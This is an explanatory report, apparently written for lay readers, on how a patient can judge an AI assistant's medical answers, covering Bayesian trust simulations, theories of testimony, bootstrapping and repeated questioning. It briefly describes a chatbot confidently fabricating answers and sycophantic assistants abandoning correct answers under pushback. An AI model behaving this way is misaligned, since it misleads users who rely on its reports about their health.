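Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, prove a general version of this result. When people are unsure how a signal relates to the truth, their long-run beliefs depend on how plausible they initially found the observed frequency of signals under each hypothesis. Even a tiny amount of this uncertainty can leave two people in lasting disagreement. In one example, inspectors are looking for a secret nuclear programme. Radioactive residue at three sites would look like proof, but residue in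 every building in the country would suggest faulty instruments. The paper also shows that when the uncertainty is small, the two people's beliefs can stay close for a long time before they diverge. Lasting disagreement in theory may therefore matter little to someone with only a few dozen answers.

Two people's beliefs can also move apart after they see the same evidence, just because they initially trusted its source differently. *The role of source reliability in belief polarisation* (Henderson and Gebharter, 2021) shows that this can happen even when neither person's opinion of the claim affects how they weigh the evidence.

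Merdes and colleagues argue from the permanence of the starting trust that joint updating can't count as learning a source's reliability, since the revised trust plays no part in later judgments about the claim. This seems too harsh, because the revised trust does affect later judgments, through the combinations of claim and source that the listener tracks. The starting trust also persists because all the reports concern one claim. A patient who asks about many claims, and has sound opinions about some of them, can gradually replace the starting trust with evidence, as began to happen in the ten-claim table.

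### Ten reports in a simulated world

Updating sequentially is a shortcut, but it may still work well in practice. Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2018) tested this with computer simulations in *How good is your evidence and how would you know?*, and Merdes and colleagues later repeated the simulations with the Bovens–Hartmann model added.

In each run, one source reported ten times on one claim, which was either true or false. The simulated listener, or agent, updated its belief in the claim and its trust in the source after every report. The researchers varied the source's true accuracy and the base rate of true claims from 0 to 100% in steps of five points, and ran each of the 441 (21 × 21) combinations 1,000 times. They scored the final belief by squared error, its squared distance from the truth. An agent that is certain and right scores 0, one that stays at 50% scores 0.25, and one that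 is certain and wrong scores 1.

The agents began with a belief of 50% and a trust of about two-thirds. For comparison, a "fixed-trust" agent assumed throughout that the source was 66% accurate and never tried to find out more.

The agents that updated their trust were about as accurate as the fixed-trust agent. Von Sydow and colleagues report that Olsson's agent did slightly worse than the fixed-trust agent when the source was well above chance. Olsson's agent and the Bovens–Hartmann agent made almost identical errors.

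The fixed-trust agent does well because ten reports usually make the answer clear to anyone who knows whether the source is more often right or wrong. If an 80% accurate source gives eight correct reports and two wrong ones, an agent that assumes it is about 67% accurate ends up 98% sure of the truth. An agent that knew the true figure would be more than 99.9% sure, which is only a small improvement.

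The simulations differ from the patient's situation because the simulated source answers one question ten times with independent errors, while the patient asks 100 different questions and gets one answer to each. Ten answers based on the same outdated dosing rule would not correct one another as answers with independent errors can. The simulations also tested only sequential updating. Suppose an agent starts at 50% with the beta(2,1) curve and hears yes four times in a row. It would be 94% sure with fixed trust of two-thirds and 97% sure with Olsson's sequential method, but only 83% sure with joint updating, which is what the starting assumptions imply. The sequential agent is overconfident because the first answers raise its trust, which leads it to give later answers more weight without allowing for the chance that all four are wrong together.

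### Catching a consistent liar

None of the agents that started at 50% could recognise a source that was usually wrong. The Bovens–Hartmann model does not allow for such a source. Olsson's model does, but its agent still failed to recognise one, and a few steps of the calculation show why.

Suppose the claim is true and the source always lies. The first "no" lowers the agent's belief to 33% and leaves its trust at 0.67. The second "no" fits what the agent now believes, so trust rises. After three consistent lies, belief in the true claim is down to 10% and trust is up to 0.75. Starting from a neutral average trust of exactly 0.5 would not help, because an Olsson agent would then learn nothing about the claim from a report.

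In a second experiment, the researchers told the agents the base rate and let them use it as their starting belief. If 95% of such claims are true, an agent that hears "no" twice about a true claim still gives it a 90% chance of being true, while its trust in the adviser falls to 0.43. Because that is below one half, the agent now correctly treats the adviser as a liar, and each further "no" strengthens its belief in the claim.

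With a base rate of 70%, the same two lies reduce belief to 42% and trust only to 0.61. The next lie fits the agent's new opinion, so trust begins to recover. The outcome depends on whether trust or belief falls below one half first. This fits what Merdes and colleagues found across the full range of settings. At extreme base rates, the trust of Olsson's agent came close to the source's true accuracy, and its errors with anti-reliable sources were noticeably smaller than those of the other agents. But errors remained large over much of the range.

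When the source was highly accurate and the base rate extreme, however, Olsson's agent did worse knowing the base rate than not knowing it, and worse than the fixed-trust agent. This can happen in the 95% case, where one claim in 20 is false. An honest source will say no to a false claim every time, but a liar would say no to a true one just as often. Because the agent starts out expecting the claim to be true, it wrongly decides that the source is a liar and becomes surer of the false claim. Merdes and colleagues observe that, at such base rates, agents that update their trust come close to ignoring the reports.

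### Luck in the early answers

A sequential agent's trust and beliefs depend on each other, so a few unlucky early answers can have lasting effects. In *Knowledge through social networks*, Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2024) simulated groups of 30 to 90 agents that all began 50% sure of a claim. Some could talk to their neighbours, while others received the same evidence from the world but talked to nobody. The researchers called a group polarised if at least one member was more than 99.9% sure that the claim was true and another was more than 99.9% sure that it was false.

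Groups of isolated agents never polarised when their trust was fixed, but sometimes did when they updated it, even though all the members had started out alike and their evidence was equally good. Communication increased polarisation for both kinds of agent. As in the earlier work, updating trust made little difference to average accuracy.

The 99.9% threshold exaggerates the contrast between the isolated agents. Each received about five reports from the world on average. A fixed-trust agent needs eleven more reports on one side than on the other to cross the threshold, so it could hardly ever have crossed it. Olsson's agent can cross it after seven reports in a row on the same side. But Hahn and colleagues (2024) also measured the widest gap between neighbouring beliefs in each group, and this measure confirmed their main findings.

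The same feedback can help early on. In simulations with 50 agents and a claim that was always true, von Sydow and colleagues found that communicating agents that updated their trust at first approached the truth faster than those with fixed trust. With a 66% accurate source, the fixed-trust agents later overtook them, because some of the groups that updated their trust had settled on the wrong answer. A quick, mostly correct judgment may still be useful if the question is whether to stop taking a drug tonight. Von Sydow and colleagues did not fully agree among themselves on how to interpret these results. They also note that they averaged beliefs, and that squared error, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily, would have made the agents that updated their trust look worse.

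### How much the models can do

Merdes and colleagues conclude that neither model solves the problem of judging a source that has no record of checked answers. The evidence supports them, though the two forms of updating fail for different reasons. Sequential updating misweighs the evidence, and in the simulations it did little better than a reasonable fixed guess. Joint updating weighs the evidence correctly, but with a single claim it can distinguish a source that is usually right from one that is wrong just as often only by relying on the trust it started with.

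The liar results apply somewhat less to ordinary advisers, because the simulations covered anti-reliable sources as fully as reliable ones, whereas von Sydow and colleagues suggest that more real sources are mostly right than mostly wrong. For an assistant that is usually right, the more relevant finding is that updating trust barely improved the accuracy of the agents' beliefs, even when the source was good.

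Even so, the models are useful. They show that a surprising report should usually change both beliefs, and by how much, given the listener's stated assumptions. They also show which assumptions matter, such as how often a careless source would say yes. According to *Expectation-Based Bayesian Belief Revision* (Merdes, 2018), the published code for the simulations, updating trust fails under unfavourable conditions but can beat a fixed guess when the listener's background knowledge is accurate enough.

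A richer description of the source may also help. *The Bias‐and‐Expertise Model* (2025) describes a source by its bias and its expertise instead of a single quality of reliability, so a listener can attribute a doubtful claim to either bias or lack of expertise. The distinction would matter to the patient, because an assistant that seemed biased towards one brand of drug might still be a good guide to side effects, whereas one that lacked medical knowledge would not. But the participants in that research could infer bias or lack of expertise because the experimenters had given them separate evidence about the claims.

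Merdes and colleagues point out that the order of results rarely matters with a medical test, because its users don't expect to learn from their own results how reliable it is. They rely on the extensive testing it had to pass before it reached the market.

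## Is it reasonable to trust an unchecked source, and can its own record certify it?

Every calculation so far has started from the patient's estimate, before any evidence, of how reliable the assistant is. Philosophers who study testimony, meaning anything we learn from what others tell us, ask what could make such initial trust reasonable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* begins with two people who tell you that your favourite team won last night. One is a friend you know to be a highly reliable sports reporter. The other is a stranger, and you have no evidence about the stranger's honesty either way. It is clearly reasonable to believe the friend, but philosophers have disagreed since the eighteenth century about whether it is reasonable to believe the stranger. Someone who opens an AI assistant for the first time, knowing nothing about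 it, faces the same question.

### Evidence before belief

In a 1748 essay, David Hume traced our confidence in testimony to our experience of the "usual conformity of facts to the reports of witnesses". *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models* (DuVall, 2026) treats the essay as the classic source of reductionism, the view that a hearer may believe a speaker only with positive reasons to think the testimony reliable, and that these reasons must not ultimately rest on more testimony. For reductionists, testimony draws all its authority from perception (you heard what the speaker said), memory (such reports have usually turned out right) and inference from the two.

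The best argument for reductionism is that anything weaker would excuse gullibility. If readers needed no positive reasons to trust a source, they could reasonably believe a random blogger as long as they had no specific reason to doubt the post.

The main objection to reductionism is that hardly anybody has the evidence it requires. To find out whether Alice usually tells the truth, you may have to ask Bill, and then ask Carly about Bill. The chain either leads back to Alice or never ends. The philosopher C. A. J. Coady made this objection in *Testimony* (1992), and added that nobody has time to confirm a fair sample of what they have heard about history, medicine and biology.

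Many reductionists therefore ask only for evidence about this speaker, on this subject and occasion. If a friend tells you he has a new puppy, you can go and see it, and after a few such checks you know how far to trust him about pets. Critics say that even this is too much to ask. A three-year-old has had no chance to check what a parent says, and a traveller who asks a passer-by for directions knows almost nothing about them, yet both seem to learn from what they are told. Some reductionists reply that the setting also provides evidence, since people who stop to give directions seldom have a reason to lie.

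The patient with the blood-pressure drug has a little of the evidence a reductionist wants, because the assistant said the drug could cause dizziness and the patient then felt dizzy. Published test results would add more, but the patient knows them only from the testers' own reports, so a strict reductionist would also ask for evidence that the testers are reliable.

When a person gets the familiar points right, it is often reasonable to infer from that small record that they will get the neighbouring ones right too. As *On trusting chatbots* (Magnus 2025) explains, it would be a coincidence if their knowledge ran out exactly where yours did. Magnus thinks the inference is much weaker for chatbots, and gives an example from 2023. ChatGPT could explain the "argument from inductive risk", a much-discussed topic in the philosophy of science, fairly well. It said it had no information when asked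 at the start of a conversation about the closely related "James–Rudner–Douglas thesis", a label that appears in only a handful of papers. But when asked the same question after a conversation about inductive risk, it produced several confident paragraphs, many of them wrong. A reader who trusted them because the explanation of inductive risk was accurate would have been misled.

That chatbot is long out of date, but the problem remains because a good average score, as in the graduate economics exam, is weak evidence that any particular answer is correct. Magnus also notes that companies change their chatbots between conversations, so the record a patient has built up may belong to an earlier version.

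### Belief by default

Non-reductionists say that a hearer may believe what a speaker says unless there is a reason for doubt. Thomas Reid, a contemporary of Hume, compared testimony with perception. Nobody proves that their eyes are reliable before using them, and Reid thought nature had equipped us for testimony in the same way, with tendencies to tell the truth and to believe what we hear, and some sense of when not to believe it. If perception can support belief without first being proven reliable, it seems arbitrary to demand such proof for testimony. This parallel is probably the best argument for the view, and it also explains how the three-year-old can learn from a parent.

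Tyler Burge gave the default a different basis in *Content Preservation* (1993). He argued that being able to understand a message that presents something as true is a sign that it comes from a rational source. Reason aims at truth, so a rational source is, other things being equal, a guide to it. You are therefore entitled to accept the message unless you have stronger reasons not to. This entitlement differs from a justification that you could produce on request. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Entitlement*, it typically depends on facts that the believer need not understand or even be able to recognise.

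Critics say that non-reductionism makes it too easy to believe nonsense. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey imagines someone who sees a group of aliens drop a notebook, apparently written in English, which reports that hungry tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. The finder has no specific reason to doubt the report, but also has no idea whether aliens write diaries, fiction or jokes, or whether their words mean what ours do, so believing it seems irrational. Some non-reductionists respond that hearers must stay alert for signs of trouble. This helps with ordinary strangers but less with aliens, because the finder doesn't know what those signs would look like.

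### Watching each speaker

Elizabeth Fricker objects to the default more directly. In *Against Gullibility* (1994), she argues that a hearer should always assess the speaker for trustworthiness, by which she means sincerity and competence on the matter at hand. DuVall describes this assessment as a search for the best explanation of why the speaker said this on this occasion. If a friend reports seeing flying saucers, she may be joking, have lost her mind, or have seen them. The hearer should believe her only if the best explanation is that she is sincere and knows what she is talking about. Fricker later allowed young children to believe their parents without this assessment.

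Her proposal has the advantage that adults can do what it asks during a conversation, without first checking all human testimony. But they may not be good at it. Several philosophers cite evidence from social psychology that people are poor at spotting false testimony, though others read the evidence more favourably.

AI assistants make the task harder because they remove some of the usual clues. Magnus observes that people who talk fluently about a subject usually know something about it, since it is hard to learn to talk like a physicist without picking up some physics. Training on large amounts of text can produce the fluency without the knowledge. Sincerity is also hard to judge, because a mistake, sycophancy and deception can all produce the same sentence, and a patient will often have no good way to tell which of them explains an answer.

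An absurd answer still counts against a source, whether a person or a machine produced it. Magnus's chatbot named Popper and Lewis as two of the three thinkers behind the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis. Even a reader who knows no philosophy can see that something is wrong, because neither name appears in the name of the thesis.

### Does the default extend to AI?

Philosophers developed these theories for human speakers. In *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, Freiman (2024) sets out three common reasons for excluding AI systems: they lack intentions, they are not open to praise or blame for what they say, and they can't enter a relationship of trust. Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 concerns how far these reasons justify the exclusion.

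Some philosophers conclude from the missing intentions that an assistant asserts nothing. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) argues that present language models can't make assertions, but adds that this does not affect the dispute between reductionists and their opponents. That dispute is about what hearers need in order to believe, not what speakers must be like to make assertions. So the patient could accept that the assistant asserts nothing and still ask whether its output is good evidence about ibuprofen.

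Intentions matter more on Burge's account, which treats an intelligible message as a sign of a rational source. The people who wrote a model's training text cannot always serve as that source, because the model can combine their sentences into a claim that none of them made. Its text can therefore be intelligible without any rational person having vouched for it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge*, Burge later extended his theory beyond conversation between people to work done with the aid of computers. That extension is easier to make for a program that carries out known steps of a proof than for one that composes medical advice.

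In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and Flenady (2025) are mainly concerned with accountability. They follow the philosopher Robert Brandom in treating an assertion as an action for which the speaker must answer. They argue that because nobody can hold a machine responsible, its outputs can give us reasons for belief only where people accept responsibility for them. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* treats the same facts as less conclusive and presents a dilemma. Either chatbots don't really speak, despite appearances, or we need a broader notion of responsibility that could cover them.

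Patients believe a medical test strip partly because a manufacturer and a regulator are accountable for it, even though the strip itself cannot be. An AI company may take responsibility for its product in general while disclaiming it for any particular answer about drugs. Sparrow and Flenady are right that something is missing in such a case, but the output may still give the patient a reason to believe it. If the patient had good evidence that an unaccountable machine was right 95% of the time about drug interactions, it would be strange to ignore its answers.

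A related worry is that an assistant has nothing to lose. *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, a 2025 forum post, argues that a person who publicly asserts something should stake some reputation on it, and that generated text carries no such stake. This matters to a hearer because someone who will suffer for a mistake has a reason to check first, which makes mistakes less likely. The company behind an assistant does lose customers if the assistant becomes known for bad advice, but it loses nothing over a mistake that the user never discovers. Reputation therefore puts the least pressure on companies to be accurate when users can't check the answers, as with the questions in this report.

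In a master's thesis, DuVall tests language models against reductionism, non-reductionism and a mixed view, and finds that they are not credible ordinary testifiers on any of the three. Yet DuVall also concludes that they can be credible experts under the right conditions, and suggests several explanations for the apparent contradiction, including the motives of the companies that own the models. The two findings seem compatible if a model earns expert status through evidence about its performance, while we give an ordinary testifier some belief in advance. Schneider (2025) is more sceptical, and argues that chatbots do not give their users' beliefs any justification.

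Others would change the theory of testimony to include machines. Freiman proposes a separate category of "AI-testimony", and Weng Hong (2026), in *How is "AI testimony" possible?*, defends that possibility without taking human speakers as the standard. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, doubts that new definitions help much with questions such as when to defer to a machine. Bell suggests that we model AI systems as if they were human testifiers, without claiming that they are, much as a scientist uses an analogy. The usefulness of such a model depends on the similarities it relies on, so the user has to ask which features of human testimony matter to the question at hand and whether the machine shares them.

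Google researchers Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) put more weight on performance in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*. They describe language models as agents that pursue knowledge and shape what the public knows, and they treat the models' reliability and calibration as highly consequential for people's choices.

The case for extending a default entitlement to assistants looks weak, whatever one decides about intentions. Reid's default rested on a natural human tendency to tell the truth. The nearest equivalent in an assistant is whatever tendency its training has produced, which has to be discovered by testing. Anyone who cites those tests is providing the evidence that reductionists require. An entitlement that depends on facts the patient can't recognise would be little help anyway, because the patient might never know they had it. It would also permit belief without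 determining whether the patient should be 60% or 95% confident.

Magnus goes too far in the other direction by arguing that a chatbot can't be an authority because it has only a model of discourse and no concern for truth. A source can be accurate without caring about truth, as a fuel gauge is, and the models tested on Colombian law averaged over 70%. Magnus's closing rule still holds, though. It says that people shouldn't trust a chatbot unless they have a reason they can explain clearly. The easiest reason to give is that the chatbot has always been right so far.

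### Roxanne's fuel gauge

In *Reliabilism Leveled* (2000), Jonathan Vogel showed what is wrong with that reason. Titelbaum retells the case in *Tell Me You Love Me*. Roxanne forms beliefs about her petrol tank by reading her car's fuel gauge. The gauge is reliable, but she has never checked it and has no reason to think it reliable or unreliable. She then reasons as follows.

1. She looks at the gauge and sees that it reads "full".
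2. She believes, because of the gauge, that the tank is full.
3. She puts the two beliefs together. The gauge reads "full" and the tank is full, so the gauge is right this time.
4. She does the same the next day, when it reads "one quarter", and on many days after that.
5. She notes that the gauge has been right every time, and concludes that it is reliable.

She has never looked into the tank or measured how much petrol she put in. Her conclusion happens to be true, but she plainly hasn't found it out. Philosophers call this procedure bootstrapping, after the impossible feat of lifting yourself by your own bootstraps.

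Vogel aimed the case at reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if and only if a reliable process produced it. Each of Roxanne's steps seems to satisfy that condition. Her eyesight is reliable, the gauge is reliable, combining two true beliefs gives another true belief, and generalising from many cases is an accepted way to learn. A reliabilist therefore appears to have no grounds for rejecting her conclusion.

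Stewart Cohen argued in *Basic Knowledge and the Problem of Easy Knowledge* (2002) that reliabilism shares this problem with any theory on which a source can give you knowledge before you know that the source is reliable. Kallestrup, in *Bootstrap and rollback*, calls such knowledge basic, and finds recent attempts to accept the conclusions bootstrapped from it unsatisfactory. But rejecting basic knowledge is also difficult, because if you must know that your eyes are reliable before you can learn anything by looking, it is hard to see how you could ever begin.

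Cohen's problem also has a version with a single observation. A table looks red, so you believe it is red. If it is red, it isn't a white table under red light. You seem to have ruled out that possibility without checking the lights.

In the earlier cough example, the chance that the assistant would say yes by mistake was 0.7 × 0.2, or 14%, before it answered. Once it had said yes, the chance that this answer was a mistake was 14/38, or 37%. A patient who reasons "the drug can cause a cough, so the assistant was right to say so" wrongly dismisses the possibility of a mistake, which the answer made more than twice as likely.

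### An assistant with a perfect record

Suppose the patient treats the assistant as Roxanne treats her gauge. The patient reads each of the 100 answers, believes it, and then marks it correct because it agrees with what the patient now believes, so the assistant scores 100 out of 100. Someone who began by treating every accuracy from 0 to 100% as equally likely would estimate from such a record that the assistant is about 99% accurate. The pharmacist who sorted the same answers found 80 correct. The patient would still have counted 100 if only 20 had been correct.

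Few people would keep such a tally on purpose, but it is easier to do by accident, because people remember facts for longer than they remember where they got them. In the earlier table of ten claims, the first patient's trust in the assistant rose from 50% to 81%. Suppose that three of the five beliefs that the answers matched, about grapefruit, dizziness and missed doses, had come from the same assistant last winter, and that the patient had forgotten this. If the assistant is simply repeating itself, those three matches are no evidence that it is reliable. The remaining two matches and one clash multiply to 1.64² × 0.36, or about 0.97, which leaves trust at 49%, so all of the apparent gain came from the three repeated claims.

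The same problem can arise when a patient says an assistant "has never let me down". A year without a noticed error is good evidence if the patient would have noticed most errors, but if they would have noticed hardly any, the record is almost as uninformative as Roxanne's.

### A test that cannot fail

Titelbaum calls Roxanne's procedure a "no-lose" investigation because it could support the gauge's reliability but could not undermine it. She gets her belief about the tank from the gauge, so the two can never disagree. Titelbaum proposes that a theory of knowledge should not permit such investigations, and argues that anyone who accepts this and also wants to avoid scepticism must give up either closure (the principle that we know what we validly deduce from what we know) or externalism (the view that facts beyond a person's own perspective can settle whether a belief is justified).

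Roxanne would record a "match" every day whether her gauge was perfect or broken. In Bayesian terms, the probability of a match is 1 for every possible accuracy, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and even a thousand matches leave her trust in the gauge unchanged. Beddor (2026), in *The Reliabilist and the Bayesian*, argues more generally that Bayesian tools can solve some of the most pressing problems for reliabilism, and they do seem well suited to this one. They let someone accept that reliable processes produce good beliefs while denying that Roxanne has gathered any evidence of her gauge's accuracy.

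In *Bootstrapping in General* (2010), Jonathan Weisberg showed that the problem also arises for people who start with good reasons to trust their source. Suppose the patient has learned from sound outside tests that the assistant is 80% accurate, so believing its answers is fairly reasonable. If the patient then marks every answer as correct and concludes from this that the assistant is 99% accurate, that conclusion is still unjustified.

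According to Weisberg, the patient has treated the output of one uncertain inference as data for another. Each answer is only 80% likely to be right, so the patient should expect eight correct answers out of ten. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are correct is about 11%. If the patient keeps track of these probabilities, the figure stays at the original 80%. It rises to 99% only because the patient counts "probably true" as "true" ten or a hundred times.

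This suggests a rule against reasoning from a source's conclusions back to its reliability. Douven and Kelp (2013), in *Proper bootstrapping*, think a complete ban would be too strong, because scientists often do something similar. Clark Glymour had earlier pointed out that they use a theory to calculate the quantities with which they test it. They may measure the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas, use the gas law to work out its constant, and then check the law against a second set of measurements. The law helps to produce its own test, but the second set could still contradict it. Douven and Kelp argue that fairly modest restrictions on this kind of reasoning are enough to rule out Roxanne's.

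The patient could give an assistant a test of that sort by asking how strong each tablet is, how many to take in a day, and what the total daily dose should be. If the answers are 5 mg, two tablets and 20 mg, at least one is wrong. Because the answers could have clashed, their agreement is some evidence that the assistant is reliable. The evidence is weak, though, because an assistant that has learned an outdated dose may still give three answers that agree. Passing a test is evidence of reliability only if the source could have failed, and the strength of that evidence depends on how often an unreliable source would have failed.

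David James Barnett, a philosopher at Union College, thinks Roxanne's mistake comes earlier, when she believes that the tank is full. In his view, a person may not rely on a questionable source about anything, including its own reliability. This fits reductionism well, and it implies that someone with no evidence about an assistant should believe neither its answers nor its record. But Barnett's explanation seems not to cover the patient who had good reason to expect 80% accuracy and ended up expecting 99%, because that patient's source was not questionable. Weisberg's account covers both cases, which is a reason to prefer it as the general explanation.

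### Eyesight and other sources we cannot replace

If circular support is always worthless, our trust in our senses may be unjustified too. William Alston considered this problem in *Epistemic Circularity* (1986). Suppose you defend perception by listing many times when you seemed to see something and it was there. You know it was there only because you looked, touched it, or used another sense. Alston called this argument epistemically circular because you have to rely on perception to get its premises. It is not circular in the ordinary logical sense, since its conclusion is not one of its premises.

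Alston argued that such an argument could still justify its conclusion, provided that perception is in fact reliable and that we can have justified perceptual beliefs without first showing that it is. But the argument could not persuade anyone who doubted perception. Alston later stressed that it does little to separate reliable sources from unreliable ones, since a crystal-ball gazer who checks past visions by consulting the ball will also find an excellent record. James Van Cleve's *Is Knowledge Easy—or Impossible?* (2003) argues that if no source can give us knowledge until we have shown it to be reliable, we know nothing. Van Cleve was uncomfortable with allowing some easy knowledge but preferred it to that conclusion.

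The defence of trusting our eyes without independent proof doesn't extend to an AI assistant. Nobody can set perception aside and test it from outside, but the patient can ring a pharmacist, read the leaflet in the box, or ask a doctor. Roxanne could put a stick in the tank to check the gauge. Alston's and Van Cleve's arguments depend on the lack of any alternative, so they don't apply to a source we can do without.

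The same reply limits what non-reductionists can conclude from Coady's regress. It may be impossible to check testimony as a whole without relying on testimony somewhere, but we can still check one speaker, Alice, by asking Bill and Carly about her. An AI assistant is in Alice's position. Even if human testimony as a whole deserves the standing Reid gave it, that doesn't give any one adviser the same standing.

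Some patients depend on an assistant more than this suggests, because they can't afford a doctor or live far from one. Their situation may make it reasonable to rely on the assistant's advice, but it gives them no evidence that the advice is right, and so no reason to trust it. The contrast with eyesight would be weaker if the pharmacist and the leaflet's writer both consulted the same assistant, because the pharmacist could then repeat the assistant's mistake instead of catching it.

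If we treat the assistant as a gauge, we also have to decide how to treat our own judgment. Roger White's *On Treating Oneself and Others as Thermometers* (2009) starts from the idea that we use other people's beliefs as more or less reliable indicators of the facts, as we would use a thermometer, and asks whether we should regard our own beliefs in the same way. If one thermometer in a room reads 20 degrees and another reads 25, nobody can tell from the readings alone which is wrong. Similarly, someone who treats both parties to a disagreement as thermometers can't favour their own side without a prior reason to think themselves more reliable.

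A patient can therefore bootstrap in the opposite direction. The second patient in the ten-claim table counted the assistant's correct answer about missed doses against it. If this patient had recorded every clash as the assistant's error, they would have ended up with a long list of the assistant's mistakes and a flawless record of their own, without anyone checking any of the claims.

### What the patient may believe

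Suppose the assistant tells the patient not to take ibuprofen with the drug, and the patient has a year of its earlier answers, all unchecked. The theories differ on whether the patient may believe this answer, but most agree on what the earlier answers add.

| View | May the patient believe the answer? | Do the unchecked answers raise trust? |
|---|---|---|
| Reductionism | Only as far as independent evidence about the assistant supports it | No |
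| Non-reductionism, extended to AI | Yes, unless there is a reason for doubt | No; the default stays a default |
| Non-reductionism, for human speakers only | Only with evidence, as for any instrument | No |
| Fricker's monitoring | Yes, if the best explanation of the answer is that the assistant has this right | Only where an error would have shown |
| Simple reliabilism | Yes, if the assistant is in fact reliable, whether or not the patient can tell | Apparently yes, which is Vogel's objection to it |

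The last column assumes that defenders of each view accept some ban on bootstrapping, as Titelbaum and Weisberg recommend. A non-reductionist who counted every believed answer as a success would have the same problem as the simple reliabilist.

In practice, reductionists and non-reductionists disagree less about whether trust is reasonable than the table suggests. Hardly anyone now comes to an AI assistant knowing as little about it as the finder knows about the aliens' notebook. The patient has probably read about such systems, seen one make mistakes, and heard from people who use them at work. A reductionist who accepts that background as evidence could let the patient give the ibuprofen warning a good deal of weight, much as a non-reductionist would. They would disagree about an unfamiliar app with no published tests and no known maker. A non-reductionist who extends the default to AI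 would let the patient believe it, while a reductionist would tell the patient to ask someone else.

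## Does it help to ask the same adviser again, or how sure it is?

So far the patient has taken one answer to each question, but could easily get much more from an AI assistant. The patient can ask about ibuprofen again tomorrow, ask in different words, or ask how sure the assistant is, and none of this requires anyone who knows the right answer.

### Three readings of one question

Doctors often repeat a test on the same person, and statisticians have worked out what can be learned from the repeats when there is no perfect test to compare them with. Walter (2021), in *Estimation of diagnostic test accuracy*, derives a "Rule of Three", under which three or more readings per person are enough to estimate the test's accuracy. The rule also holds if the three readings come from different tests or clinicians stop retesting a person after the first positive result.

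For yes-or-no results, the rule comes from counting the unknowns, which are the base rate, sensitivity and specificity. One reading per person supplies only one number, the share of yeses. Two readings of the same test supply the shares of people with zero, one and two yeses, but these must add up to 100%, so only two of them are independent. Three readings supply three independent numbers, as many as there are unknowns.

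Suppose the patient asks 10,000 questions three times each, and the assistant generates each answer independently, with 80% sensitivity and specificity.

| Yeses out of three | True answer is yes | True answer is no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,536 | 56 | 1,592 |
| 2 | 1,152 | 672 | 1,824 |
| 1 | 288 | 2,688 | 2,976 |
| 0 | 24 | 3,584 | 3,608 |

The patient sees only the totals in the last column, but only two combinations of the three unknowns would now be expected to produce them. These are the true combination and its mirror image, in which the assistant is 20% accurate and the base rate is 70%. If the patient assumes that sensitivity and specificity are equal, the calculation is short. An assistant with accuracy a gives split verdicts on a share 3a(1 − a) of the questions. Here 48% of the verdicts are split, so a(1 − a) is 0.16, and a is either 80% or 20%.

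Asking this assistant the same question repeatedly would also make its answers much more trustworthy. When it gives the same answer three times, it is right more than 98% of the time.

All of this depends on conditional independence, which means that once the true answer is fixed, one report carries no information about another report's errors. A blood test that reacts to a harmless antibody breaks this condition because it will be wrong about the same person every time. An AI assistant that learned a wrong fact in training will break it too.

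An assistant might always be right on 80 of the patient's 100 questions and always wrong on the other 20. It would never give a split verdict, so a(1 − a) would be zero and the formula would return an accuracy of 100%. Its true accuracy would be 80%, and three identical answers would also have an 80% chance of being correct.

Most assistants presumably fall between these extremes, but the formula overestimates their accuracy too. Suppose an assistant knows the answer to 60 questions, has a wrong fact about 10, and in effect tosses a coin on the remaining 30. It is 75% accurate, but its answers will split on about 22 questions, which gives an estimate of 92%. The estimate is too high whenever an assistant is right more often than not and finds some questions harder than others, because the formula counts both the questions it has mastered and those it consistently gets wrong as perfect performance.

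How the patient repeats the question also matters. In the same conversation, the assistant can see its previous answer and may stick to it. Asking "Are you sure?" is worse, because a sycophantic assistant may treat the question as a hint and abandon a correct answer. A fresh conversation avoids both problems if the assistant keeps no memory of earlier conversations, but it doesn't correct a wrong fact.

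### Errors that come back the same

In 2022, Xuezhi Wang and colleagues at Google introduced self-consistency voting, in which a model works through a problem many times and the most common final answer is chosen. On a set of grade-school maths problems, it raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model from about 56% to 74%. Voting suits arithmetic because there are many ways to go wrong, and they lead to different numbers. If a model reaches the right number 40% of the time and its wrong answers are scattered, the vote will nearly always be correct. But if the other 60% of its answers are all the same wrong number, voting will reduce its accuracy from 40% to almost zero.

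Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed in 2023, uses the same idea to flag answers that a model may have made up. The model answers a question several times, and a second program groups the answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one. The entropy measures how widely the answers are spread over the groups, and a high value is a warning. For ten answers, it is zero if they all mean the same thing, 1 bit if they split evenly between two meanings, and about 3.3 bits if they all have different meanings.

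Comparing repeated answers can't reveal an error that the model makes every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues (*Too Consistent to Detect*, 2025) measured how common such errors are in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. They took a model's preferred answer to each question, generated 15 more with some randomness, and called a wrong answer a self-consistent error if all 16 meant the same thing. As the models got larger, errors that varied between attempts became much rarer, but self-consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more so.

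They then tested four kinds of error detector on four models. They scored each detector by the probability that it rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Semantic entropy scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on errors that varied, but between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent ones. This drop follows almost directly from the definition, since self-consistent errors have close to the lowest possible entropy. A more telling result is that asking the model whether its own answer was true also worked less well on self-consistent errors, scoring 0.53 to 0.75, compared with 0.67 to 0.85 on the others.

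The best detectors were small networks that took the model's internal activity as input, but Tan and colleagues had to train them on questions with known answers. Adding a second model's internal activity improved the detectors, because different models often had different self-consistent errors.

These models date from 2024, and current ones make far fewer mistakes. If the pattern has held, asking again becomes less useful as assistants improve. Suppose an older assistant gets 20 questions in 100 wrong, and its answer varies on 15 of them but stays the same on the other five. If its successor makes only three errors that vary but the same five that don't, the patient can't find five of its eight errors by asking again.

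### Contradictions set a minimum error

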